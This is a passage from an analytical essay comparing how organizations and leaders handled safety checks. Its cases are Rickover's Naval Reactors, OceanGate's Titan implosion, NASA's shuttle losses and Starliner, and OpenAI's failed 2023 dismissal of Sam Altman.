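The order does not mention written dissent, concurrence or the duty to look for opposing views. Those depend on the program's own rules and habits, which a new director could weaken. The order also makes the director responsible for both building reactors and setting and enforcing their safety standards. Reagan and Congress made Rickover's kind of power permanent without creating much of a check on it. In 2003 the only outside safety review of the reactors came from the civilian nuclear regulator and its advisory committee, which examined new designs.

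Like Robert Noyce at SEMATECH, Rickover had begun routinizing his authority while he was still in charge. He had created the manuals, schools, audits and examining boards, and had refused only to arrange his own replacement. Some of his personal habits also became duties of the office. In 2003 the director still interviewed every candidate, personally approved the start-up of each new reactor, and supervised its first trial at sea.

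### Was it the person, the rules, the money or the reactors?

By 2003 the program had built 27 reactor designs, put them in 210 ships and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation without an accident (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the risk were one accident every 1,000 reactor-years, the fleet would almost certainly have had one by then. If it were one every 5,000, the fleet would still have had about a 34% chance of having none. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk as high as one in 1,000, but it doesn't show that the risk is lower than one in 5,000.

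The type of reactor explains part of Naval Reactors' safety record. Naval reactors are designed to regulate themselves, have large safety margins, and give operators a long time to respond when something goes wrong. NASA judged that their failures were very unlikely to cause major damage quickly, whereas failures in a space shuttle, or in other parts of a submarine, could become catastrophes with little warning. Naval Reactors also improved the same basic technology for half a century with a small group of long-standing suppliers. Its engineers could learn from thousands of minor faults, which is impossible for people whose technology changes every few months. But this stability was partly a choice, since Rickover and his successors preferred conservative designs.

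Money also helped. Rickover was willing to tear out finished equipment because he suspected a fault, which few private companies could afford to do often. In 2003 the program's two laboratories employed about 5,500 people who worked on nothing else. The main contractors received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early, so they gained little by hurrying. The Navy also had no rival that could take its customers while it repeated a test. But money is not enough. Los Alamos also had an almost unlimited supply and still let physicists work by hand beside a plutonium core.

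The good record continued after Rickover retired, which is the best evidence that the rules themselves worked. The Navy had 103 reactors in 2003 and more during the 1980s, so at least 2,000 of the 5,400 reactor-years came after he left. SUBSAFE also supports this, because it applied strict requirements to parts of the submarine that he did not control. However, the early directors who followed Rickover had all spent their careers in his program, so his personal influence continued after his retirement.

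The rules also probably depended on Rickover himself. In the 1950s the Navy moved its officers from job to job too quickly for most of them to master a new technology, and Rickover used his reputation to win an exception. He could impose tedious procedures on admirals, shipyards and large companies because Congress trusted him more than it trusted them. They might have ignored the same procedures from a less admired engineer.

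Rickover was unusual among charismatic leaders because he had to prove himself through safety. Beach explains that even a small reactor accident would have ended Rickover's career, because so many people in the Navy wanted an excuse to get rid of him. An accident would also have delayed the whole program. Although followers rarely notice the accidents a leader prevents, Rickover's critics would have noticed a single leak. His own interests therefore aligned with his crews' safety for most of his career, and he used his enormous power to build procedures that served both.

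## What happened when nobody at OceanGate could overrule its founder?

Unlike Rickover, Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of the submersible company OceanGate, had no rivals who could have used an accident to remove him. On June 18, 2023, he was piloting the company's Titan toward the wreck of the Titanic when its hull collapsed at a depth of about 3,350 meters, killing him and the four others aboard. Several people at OceanGate had the job of preventing dangerous dives, and some of them tried. Rush overruled them, fired them or left their posts empty, and government agencies that might have stopped him did not.

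The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the fullest account, calls the disaster preventable. It draws on two years of work and nine days of public hearings.

### The company and its submersible

OceanGate, based in Everett, Washington, sold places on deep dives. A trip to the Titanic cost most passengers about $105,000 in 2021 and $250,000 from 2022. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Titan's hull was a carbon-fiber cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* calls this design novel. OceanGate built two of these hulls. It retired the first after finding a crack in 2019, and the second imploded.

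Rush was chief executive, chief pilot, board secretary and the main investor. Several employees also regarded him as the safety officer, since nobody else held that post. The Maritime Executive's *Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion* adds that he was involved in hiring, finance and the design of the submersible. Anyone who objected to a dive was therefore usually objecting to Rush, who also decided whether the objection was valid.

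### The operations director's inspection

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was an experienced submersible pilot whose job included keeping crews and clients safe. He inspected the first Titan as the engineers prepared to hand it over to his department. His report of January 18, 2018, listed 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and he wanted OceanGate to deal with them before putting the submersible through trials.

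The next day Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull in a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded. Rush said OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but his views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later and never formally answered his report. That June the company did lower the hull to 4,000 meters with nobody aboard. This was a sensible precaution, whether or not Lochridge prompted it.

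In February 2018 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, under a law that protects seamen from retaliation for reporting dangers. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never started on the case. He emailed the Coast Guard about it, but he wrote to an official who no longer handled such complaints and who never received the message. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him of giving OSHA confidential information. He withdrew his complaint in December, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle and the lack of progress.

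Procedural authority was partly to blame. Lochridge used the official channel, and two government agencies let his complaint lapse without deciding that he was wrong. The U.S. Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon the Titanic dives.

### The engineer who refused

Lochridge had found the engineering department hostile when he raised concerns, but in the spring of 2019 its director, Tony Nissen, gave Rush a similar warning. Test dives suggested that the hull was flexing too much, and Nissen refused to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic. Rush scheduled more test dives instead. On May 29, during a pre-dive inspection, a pilot shone a light into the gap behind the hull's liner and found a crack. It ran about four feet along the hull and a third of the way around.

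Nissen's refusal is the clearest example of an internal check working at OceanGate. Without it, paying passengers might have gone to the Titanic in a cracked hull. But a check has to remain in place after someone uses it, and OceanGate fired Nissen in July. By Nissen's account, Rush told him that two directors blamed him for the hull and that either he or Rush had to go. Nissen testified that his refusal had angered Rush and led to his dismissal. A company could also have an honest reason to replace a chief engineer whose prototype had cracked, but the next engineer would still have seen that Nissen was fired after refusing.

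OceanGate told customers that it had canceled the expedition because its support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. According to a former manager, Rush wanted to grind out the damage and dive again within three weeks.

The company's last director of engineering left in early 2023 and later testified that safety "was being compromised way too much". Rush did not fill the post before that year's dives. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that he left it vacant so that nobody could block the expedition. But OceanGate was also asking employees to go without pay for a time, so it may not have been able to afford a replacement.

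### Directors who admired the founder

OceanGate's bylaws put the company under its board's direction, so the directors could formally overrule Rush, but he controlled most of the information they received. OceanGate had advertised one director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, as a source of regulatory expertise. He told investigators that he had none and had repeatedly told Rush so. The admiral, who said Rush "was and always will remain to me a hero", could not recall receiving the bylaws or any meeting at which a director had objected to Rush's plans.

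According to a former director of engineering, another board member had been responsible for the hardware that monitored the hull. If the board had reviewed that system, he would have been judging his own work.

The Coast Guard's investigators believe that Rush deliberately sidelined the board. The admiral's testimony suggests that this took little effort. The directors came to hear what Rush was going to do, asked some general questions and went along with it.

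### Rules that did not bind Rush

OceanGate's 155-page health and safety manual gave the mission director, who supervised each dive from the surface, the authority to cancel any that looked unsafe. It also provided for a director of safety, but investigators could not identify anyone who had held the post. Under a separate scoring system, staff were supposed to count "strikes" before each dive and cancel after three. Investigators found no dive that OceanGate had canceled this way, and the employees they interviewed did not know how to calculate the score. The U.S. Coast Guard found "glaring disparities between their written safety protocols and their actual practices" and listed these among the causes of the disaster.

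A dive in July 2021 shows how little authority the mission director had. Titan was at about 3,800 meters when the motors that released its weights failed, so it could not surface normally. The mission director repeatedly told the crew to drop the whole tray of weights. Rush overruled the order because there was no spare tray and losing it could disrupt later expeditions. He proposed that the crew return to the seabed and wait up to 24 hours for metal parts to corrode and release the emergency weights. The crew eventually shook the weights loose and kept the tray.

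OceanGate identified one of its worst weaknesses in writing eight years before the implosion, but nobody had the power to make Rush act on it. In 2015 he piloted a test dive in an older submersible even though an employee had warned that the hatch was not properly secured. In its near-miss report, the company blamed a "get it done" mentality, which it attributed to Rush's authority and the presence of important guests.

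The Coast Guard's investigators think OceanGate would probably have avoided the disaster if it had followed its manual and let employees speak freely. This may overstate how much the written rules would have helped. Only four of the manual's pages covered safety procedures for dives. The 105-point checklist that staff used before each dive did not include an inspection of the hull or its sensors, so a crew could have completed every item and still launched a damaged submersible.

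### The warning in the hull data

Rush answered doubts about carbon fiber by pointing to the sensors on Titan's hull. Some detected the sound of breaking fibers, and others measured strain, which is how much the hull deformed under pressure. He claimed this monitoring system would warn the pilot in time to surface. He alone set the levels at which the display turned yellow or red, and no employee could explain how he had chosen them. He also rejected the engineers' request for an audible alarm. Investigators found that no crew had ever aborted a dive because of the system.

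On July 15, 2022, the people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive. The working sensors recorded a burst of sound and a sudden change in strain at the same moment. The director of engineering noticed the change and told Rush, who decided that the submersible had merely shifted in its frame and that no further investigation was needed. Nobody removed the liner to look at the hull, and Titan made three more dives that season.

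OceanGate already had the data that showed the damage. Before the bang, the strain on Titan's hull rose in proportion to depth, so a graph of strain against depth was a straight line. On each of the three dives after the bang, the line curved in shallow water. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which hid the change. Investigators concluded that layers of the carbon fiber had probably separated. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks that damage built up with every dive, which would make the bang less of a turning point.

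In this case, an engineer reported the change to Rush, and Rush did not silence anyone. But neither of them, nor anyone else on the expedition with the authority to assess Titan's safety, knew enough about carbon fiber to interpret the change. The firings had made this lack of expertise more likely, because experienced people kept leaving and OceanGate replaced many of them with contractors and volunteers.

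The second hull had reached the depth of the Titanic 13 times before its last dive. Each safe return made the danger look smaller, as in Stephen Turner's account of charisma. But if each dive weakened the hull, the 14th attempt was more dangerous than the first. Rush also made the second hull's record look longer by counting 49 dives that the scrapped first hull had made.

### Doing without outside review

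A classification society is an independent body that checks a vessel's design and construction against published technical rules. The American Bureau of Shipping, one such society, had classed OceanGate's first submersible. Rush did not have Titan classed, arguing that such societies held back innovation. In 2019 the Bahamas told OceanGate that Titan would have to be classed before it could be registered there. The company did not pursue the matter and never registered Titan in any country.

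In 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow established industry practice. Rush received a draft and phoned the head of the group behind it to complain. A Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate testified that he told Rush in 2017 that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. The reservist said Rush replied that he would operate in international waters and would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

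### The founder, the money and the regulations

All the official investigations blame poor engineering. In October 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board also blamed OceanGate's flawed analysis of its monitoring data, as Schuler reported in *NTSB Finds OceanGate’s Poor Design and Missed Damage Led to Titan Disaster* (2025). The US Coast Guard goes further in explaining why the engineering stayed poor, listing Rush's conduct, financial pressure and weak regulation among the causes.

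A shortage of money explains some of OceanGate's worst decisions in the final year. Rush advanced the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023 to keep it running. OceanGate left Titan outdoors and uncovered for most of a Newfoundland winter, although the storage yard had offered to cover it for $1,750. In 2023 it chartered a cheaper ship that had to tow Titan thousands of miles instead of carrying it on deck, which made proper inspections at sea nearly impossible. But with more money, OceanGate might have stored Titan indoors and still ignored its engineers. Rush had fired Lochridge in 2018, soon after announcing more than $5 million in bookings, and an audible alarm would have cost very little.

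Weak regulation explains why nobody outside the company stopped it. The US Coast Guard certified passenger submersibles only to a depth of 150 feet, so OceanGate had no ordinary way to get Coast Guard approval for a dive to the Titanic. With its earlier submersibles, the company had called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists" so that it could operate under the lighter rules for research vessels. International guidelines for passenger submersibles were voluntary. Canada's transport department knew that Titan operated from St. John's but not that it was unregistered, and never inspected it. Other operators had still built a strong safety record by following the industry's customary standards, and Rush could have chosen to follow them too.

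Regulators have been slow to close this gap. In August 2025 the Coast Guard's investigators recommended that the US require independent construction standards for nearly all submersibles that carry anyone besides the owner. Canada's transport department published new guidance in April 2026, but in June the Transportation Safety Board of Canada pointed out that the guidance was not enforceable and called for binding rules.

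### What one failed company can prove

OceanGate shows how a founder can disable internal checks, but not how often founders do. The company is famous because Titan imploded, so this case, like those in the high-reliability studies, was selected by its outcome. OceanGate was also small, with little more than 30 employees at its peak, which may partly explain why it had so few safety staff.

The case is also better evidence about founder control than about charisma. Rush sometimes spoke like a prophet, and told his staff that he would not force anyone to join his "religion". When a contractor complained about safety in 2022, a manager told her that she lacked an "explorer mindset". But Lochridge and Nissen still told Rush that he was wrong, and OceanGate fired them, which a hired chief executive could also have arranged. Charisma probably mattered more on the board, where the directors could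 formally overrule Rush and at least one thought he was a hero.

Rush's own exposure to the danger did not make him careful either, although he piloted Titan himself.

SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, also controls his company and inspires intense loyalty, but he needed NASA's approval to fly its astronauts. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon capsule exploded in a ground test with nobody aboard. SpaceX changed the design before the first crewed flight in May 2020, and NASA certified the system for regular crewed missions that November. By the end of 2025, the capsule had carried many crews without a death. NASA's power to refuse does not fully explain this record, since SpaceX also had far more money and experienced engineers than OceanGate.

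SpaceX's record on worker safety is more disputed. Reuters reported in 2023 that at least 600 injuries at the company since 2014 had not been made public, and that the injury rate at its Texas launch site in 2022 was about six times the space industry average. TechCrunch found in 2025 that the site's rate was still well above those of SpaceX's rivals. The comparison may be unfair, because much of the work in Texas was building and testing a giant rocket outdoors, which is closer to heavy construction than to assembling satellites. But NASA's certification covered the safety of astronauts, and gave nobody a similar veto over how fast Musk's employees had to work.

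## How did NASA's procedures fail to protect two space shuttles?

NASA had no founder for its staff to revere, and it put every space shuttle launch through formal reviews with written risk categories and signatures. It still lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven. Both times, engineers were worried about the part that failed, and managers accepted the risk through the procedures NASA had set up to control it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames both losses partly on letting the people responsible for the launch schedule also control the safety requirements.

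### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was supposed to hold back the hot gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them.

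According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, NASA gave the O-rings its most serious rating, Criticality 1, in December 1982. The rating meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that there was no reliable backup. A part with this rating needed a formal waiver to fly, and NASA granted one. Many engineers and managers continued to treat the secondary ring as a backup.

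Before each launch NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, in which contractors and then increasingly senior managers certified that the shuttle was fit to fly. When O-ring erosion came up, engineers could point to tests in which a ring still sealed after losing about three times as much rubber, and they called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, rejected this argument because the rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred".

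In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad. Gas got past a primary ring and reached the secondary one. Engineers suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber, but NASA gave low priority to testing this because such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida. That July, after engineers found an eroded secondary ring from another flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until someone has dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center and was responsible for having boosters ready on time. He also had the power to waive the constraint, and he waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

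### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected freezing temperatures for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay, and at 8:45 p.m. 34 people at three sites began a teleconference. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the O-rings on the cold flight a year earlier. Mulloy asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch.

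A contractor normally had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but Thiokol's engineers now had to show that it was unsafe. They could not do this with the charts they had. O-rings had been damaged at both 53°F and 75°F, so the link between cold and damage looked weak.

The link between cold and O-ring damage was much clearer in the full flight record. The Rogers Commission later compared all 24 earlier flights and found damaged O-rings on all four that launched below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 that launched in warmer weather. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003). The real odds are less extreme because the Commission chose the 65°F dividing line after seeing the results. Nobody made this comparison that night because the engineers' charts left out the flights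 without damage.

Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. A senior vice president told them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and they voted to launch without giving the engineers a vote. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, no one spoke. Nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

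### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that they knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to tell senior shuttle officials.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to find misconduct when she began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), but found that managers had largely followed the rules. Mulloy's waivers, which looked like evasion to outsiders, were a standard procedure that required a written engineering reason. Thiokol's engineers had themselves supported the earlier flights. Even the teleconference followed the usual pattern, in which NASA challenged a contractor's reasoning, gave more weight to numbers than to hunches, and left the decision to managers.

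Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed. The first eroded O-ring departed from the design. Engineers studied it and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and reviewers approved the next flight. From then on, similar erosion seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse erosion appeared, engineers studied it and widened the range they considered acceptable. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the one before, and nobody decided to gamble with the astronauts' lives.

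If Vaughan is right, more honest managers would not have saved Challenger. But not everyone saw the erosion as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew.

NASA's staff also trusted their procedures more with every safe flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people within the agency credited its many structures and rules for its successes. In Stephen Turner's account of charisma, followers make a similar inference when they see their leader survive a risk.

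### Columbia and the requests for images

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris during launch, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographs of foam loss from 65 of the 79 flights with available images. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to classify foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience, and to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

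In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank, and they let the deadline for fixing the problem slip until after Columbia's flight.

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. The next day engineers saw on film that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing, at a speed they later estimated at more than 500 miles an hour. No camera showed the damage clearly, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Board's day-by-day account, which Spaceflight Now republished, describes three requests. The head of the photo group asked one shuttle manager, and a contractor's manager asked another. The team assessing the damage sent its request through Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, who took it to his own engineering managers instead of the managers running the mission.

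On January 22 one shuttle manager asked the military for the pictures, and it began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They said no, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the engineers who were assessing the damage. A NASA liaison later asked the military in writing to confirm future requests through official channels.

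The engineers then learned that they could have pictures only if they showed a "mandatory need", a term that nobody had explained to them. They had to show that the damage was serious, which was what they needed the pictures to find out. Rocha wrote an e-mail that described the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his managers that NASA used posters to tell staff to speak up about dangers. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

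On January 24 so many engineers came to hear the damage team's results that some stood in the hallway. The team had used a computer model to assess the impact of a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the debris in the model's standard tests. They found no threat to the flight but stressed their uncertainty. An hour later a manager gave Ham's team a short oral summary of the briefing. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham quickly concluded that the damage only needed repair after landing. The official minutes left the subject out. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, had heard about the possible request for pictures and left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

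On February 1 hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up. According to notes from the mission, Ham said that nobody could do anything about damage even if the pictures showed it. The Board later worked out plans for a repair and for a rescue by another shuttle, either of which might have saved the crew.

NASA's managers let engineers who objected keep their jobs but reduced each objection to a risk category or a line in a briefing, whereas Stockton Rush fired people at OceanGate for objecting.

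### What the Columbia Board found

The Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The shuttle's safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to check, because shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's centers and decided how much to buy. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four overlapping posts and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but mostly listened and agreed.

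Managers were also under pressure to keep to a schedule. To win back the confidence of the White House and Congress, NASA had set February 19, 2004, as the launch date for a section of the International Space Station. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that day. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but employees described it, and the Board believed the employees. Ham was due to help manage the next shuttle launch, which NASA would have had to delay if it judged the foam a serious problem. She looked up the reasoning that had allowed flights to continue after the October strike and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

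The program had little room for delays. John Logsdon, a member of the Board, told PBS that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% each during the 1990s.

NASA had received much of this criticism before. In 1986 the Rogers Commission told it to create a safety office that was independent of its programs and had direct authority throughout the agency. NASA set up the office within months but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the centers still got most of their funding from the programs they oversaw. Government auditors objected in 1990, but NASA did not change the arrangement. Reviewers raised the lack of independence again in 1999 and 2002. By then the shuttle had flown dozens of missions since Challenger without losing a crew, so the warnings may have seemed out of date.

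The Board also thought that the Flight Readiness Review made no one accountable, because everyone responsible had to sign. Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. It also left the most senior managers knowing the least about why a risk was supposed to be acceptable, because each level shortened the engineers' analysis for the level above.

### Why the Board wanted an independent technical authority

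The Board's main organizational remedy was an independent technical authority for the shuttle, like SUBSAFE's, with sole power to waive requirements. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The Board also drew on Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that checks rockets for the US Air Force.

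The Board reasoned that a manager with a schedule to meet should not also decide whether a safety requirement applies. A waiver keeps the launch on time, while the extra risk usually goes unnoticed because most flights survive it. Even a conscientious manager in this position will find the arguments for a waiver persuasive. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that the program should not decide its own margins, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

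The power to define an anomaly also matters. Managers could ignore the October 2002 foam strike without waiving a rule because they had already given it a label that required less attention.

The Board supported its case with figures showing that rockets the Aerospace Corporation checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as funding and rocket type, so independent checking may explain only part of the gap.

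### How well the remedy held

Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, accepted the Board's report, and a NASA team agreed that the agency's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. But Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science hearing *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), worried that NASA was advertising safety reforms that did not address the problems the Board had found. SpaceRef later published a critique of NASA for endorsing the recommendations before working out whether spending the money elsewhere would reduce more risk.

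NASA opened an engineering and safety center that could run its own tests. It gave technical authority to its chief engineer and later spread that authority among the engineering organizations at its centers, outside the program managers' chain of command. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. NASA flew anyway in July 2005. The tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights again.

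The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when O'Connor and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both recommended against launching at the readiness review for the next flight because of the remaining foam risk. Michael Griffin, who had replaced O'Keefe, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station and wait for a rescue. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, and the flight returned safely.

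This was an improvement on 2003, when O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle's managers. This time the most senior official heard the objection directly from the people who held it and had to answer it openly. But Griffin was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired, so he now faced the conflict between schedule and safety himself, and nobody in the agency could overrule him.

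The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew, and retired in 2011. That record alone is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, 22 flights in a row would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

### Boeing's Starliner

Boeing developed the Starliner capsule to carry NASA's astronauts to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the station, which made it hard to steer. Its two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, docked safely. Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring them back. After months of deliberation, NASA instead sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX Crew Dragon nine months after their launch (Michigan Public, 2026). When Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, explained the decision, he cited the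 two lost shuttles and the failure to let information come forward.

A NASA investigation team completed its report on Starliner's crewed mission in November 2025, and the agency released it the following February. The report covered organizational and cultural causes as well as the thrusters. It described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission, according to Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026). Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, said the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", which could create "a culture incompatible with human spaceflight" if uncorrected, Scientific American reported. He also said that Starliner should not have carried a crew when it did, according to KQ2.

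NASA now classifies the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, along with the loss of both shuttles. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* says that Isaacman counted the failure to classify it this way at the time among the agency's mistakes. As with foam, an official label had made a dangerous event look less serious than it was.

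Isaacman was criticizing decisions made under his predecessors, and he had twice flown privately with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor. But the investigators had finished their report before he took office in December 2025. NASA's safeguards failed when the agency put two people on a capsule that was not ready, but they worked when it refused to let the crew ride the capsule home, even though the refusal embarrassed Boeing and disrupted NASA's own plans.

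### Too much bureaucracy, or too little independence?

People can draw opposite lessons from the shuttle losses. The first is that NASA had become too bureaucratic. The Board wrote that loyalty to hierarchy and procedure had replaced the agency's older habit of deferring to its working engineers. Rocha kept his e-mail to himself out of respect for the chain of command, and managers spent time checking whether a request had come through the right channel instead of asking why engineers wanted it. On this view, NASA needed fewer layers of management and more freedom for experts.

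NASA's procedures also failed because nobody independent could enforce them. Managers held engineers to the rules more strictly than they held themselves. The rules required the mission management team to meet every day, but it met only five times during Columbia's 16-day flight. Even an engineer with direct access to Linda Ham, the team's chair, would have needed her approval to get pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and she also had a schedule to keep.

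The Navy's record supports the second lesson. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE rely on paperwork at least as much as NASA did, and SUBSAFE grants few waivers, so the amount of procedure cannot explain the difference by itself. Submarines are also a more mature technology than the shuttle was, which may explain part of it. But independence would not have removed the need to listen to engineers. An independent authority that demanded numerical proof of danger could have turned down Thiokol's engineers in 1986, as Mulloy did.

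## Why could OpenAI's board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had a clear legal right to do so, and Altman had no controlling stake, so he could not block them. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him gave up their seats. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the directors had not properly explained their decision or found a successor who would defend it. Employees' belief in Altman was one of several causes of his return, and some of the people who demanded it distrusted him.

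### A board that owed nothing to investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors while capping their returns, and the nonprofit's board governed both. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

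The directors' legal duty was to the mission. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, argues that they had to judge whether Altman was running the company for its nonprofit purposes, and that they acted responsibly if they dismissed him because they thought he wasn't. But according to Fortune (2023), Helen Toner, one of the directors, said an OpenAI lawyer told her during the crisis that the company might collapse and that she would breach her duties unless she resigned. That argument suits an ordinary company better than a nonprofit, whose directors have to protect its purpose even when doing so costs money.

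The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI as chief executive, president and chief scientist, respectively. The other three were Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Several directors had recently left. In sworn testimony in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

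Unlike Stockton Rush, OceanGate's founder and main investor, Altman did not control his company, and the other directors outvoted him. His dismissal still did not last, so founders can defeat a check on their power by means other than ownership.

### From the dismissal to the return

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear." On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s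 deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

The directors told Altman of his dismissal by video call on Friday. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made their job harder. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep working for Murati. He quit the same day, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two others, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

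Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. When describing its 2019 structure, OpenAI had itself said it would merge with an organization that shared its values, even at investors' expense, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritize. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

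By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going. She replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors had told her why they thought he could not be chief executive.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and employees began signing a letter to the board. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to join the two men at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They would stay only if the whole board resigned, two new lead independent directors took over, and Altman and Brockman returned (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text). By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to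 The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, although he was still on the board.

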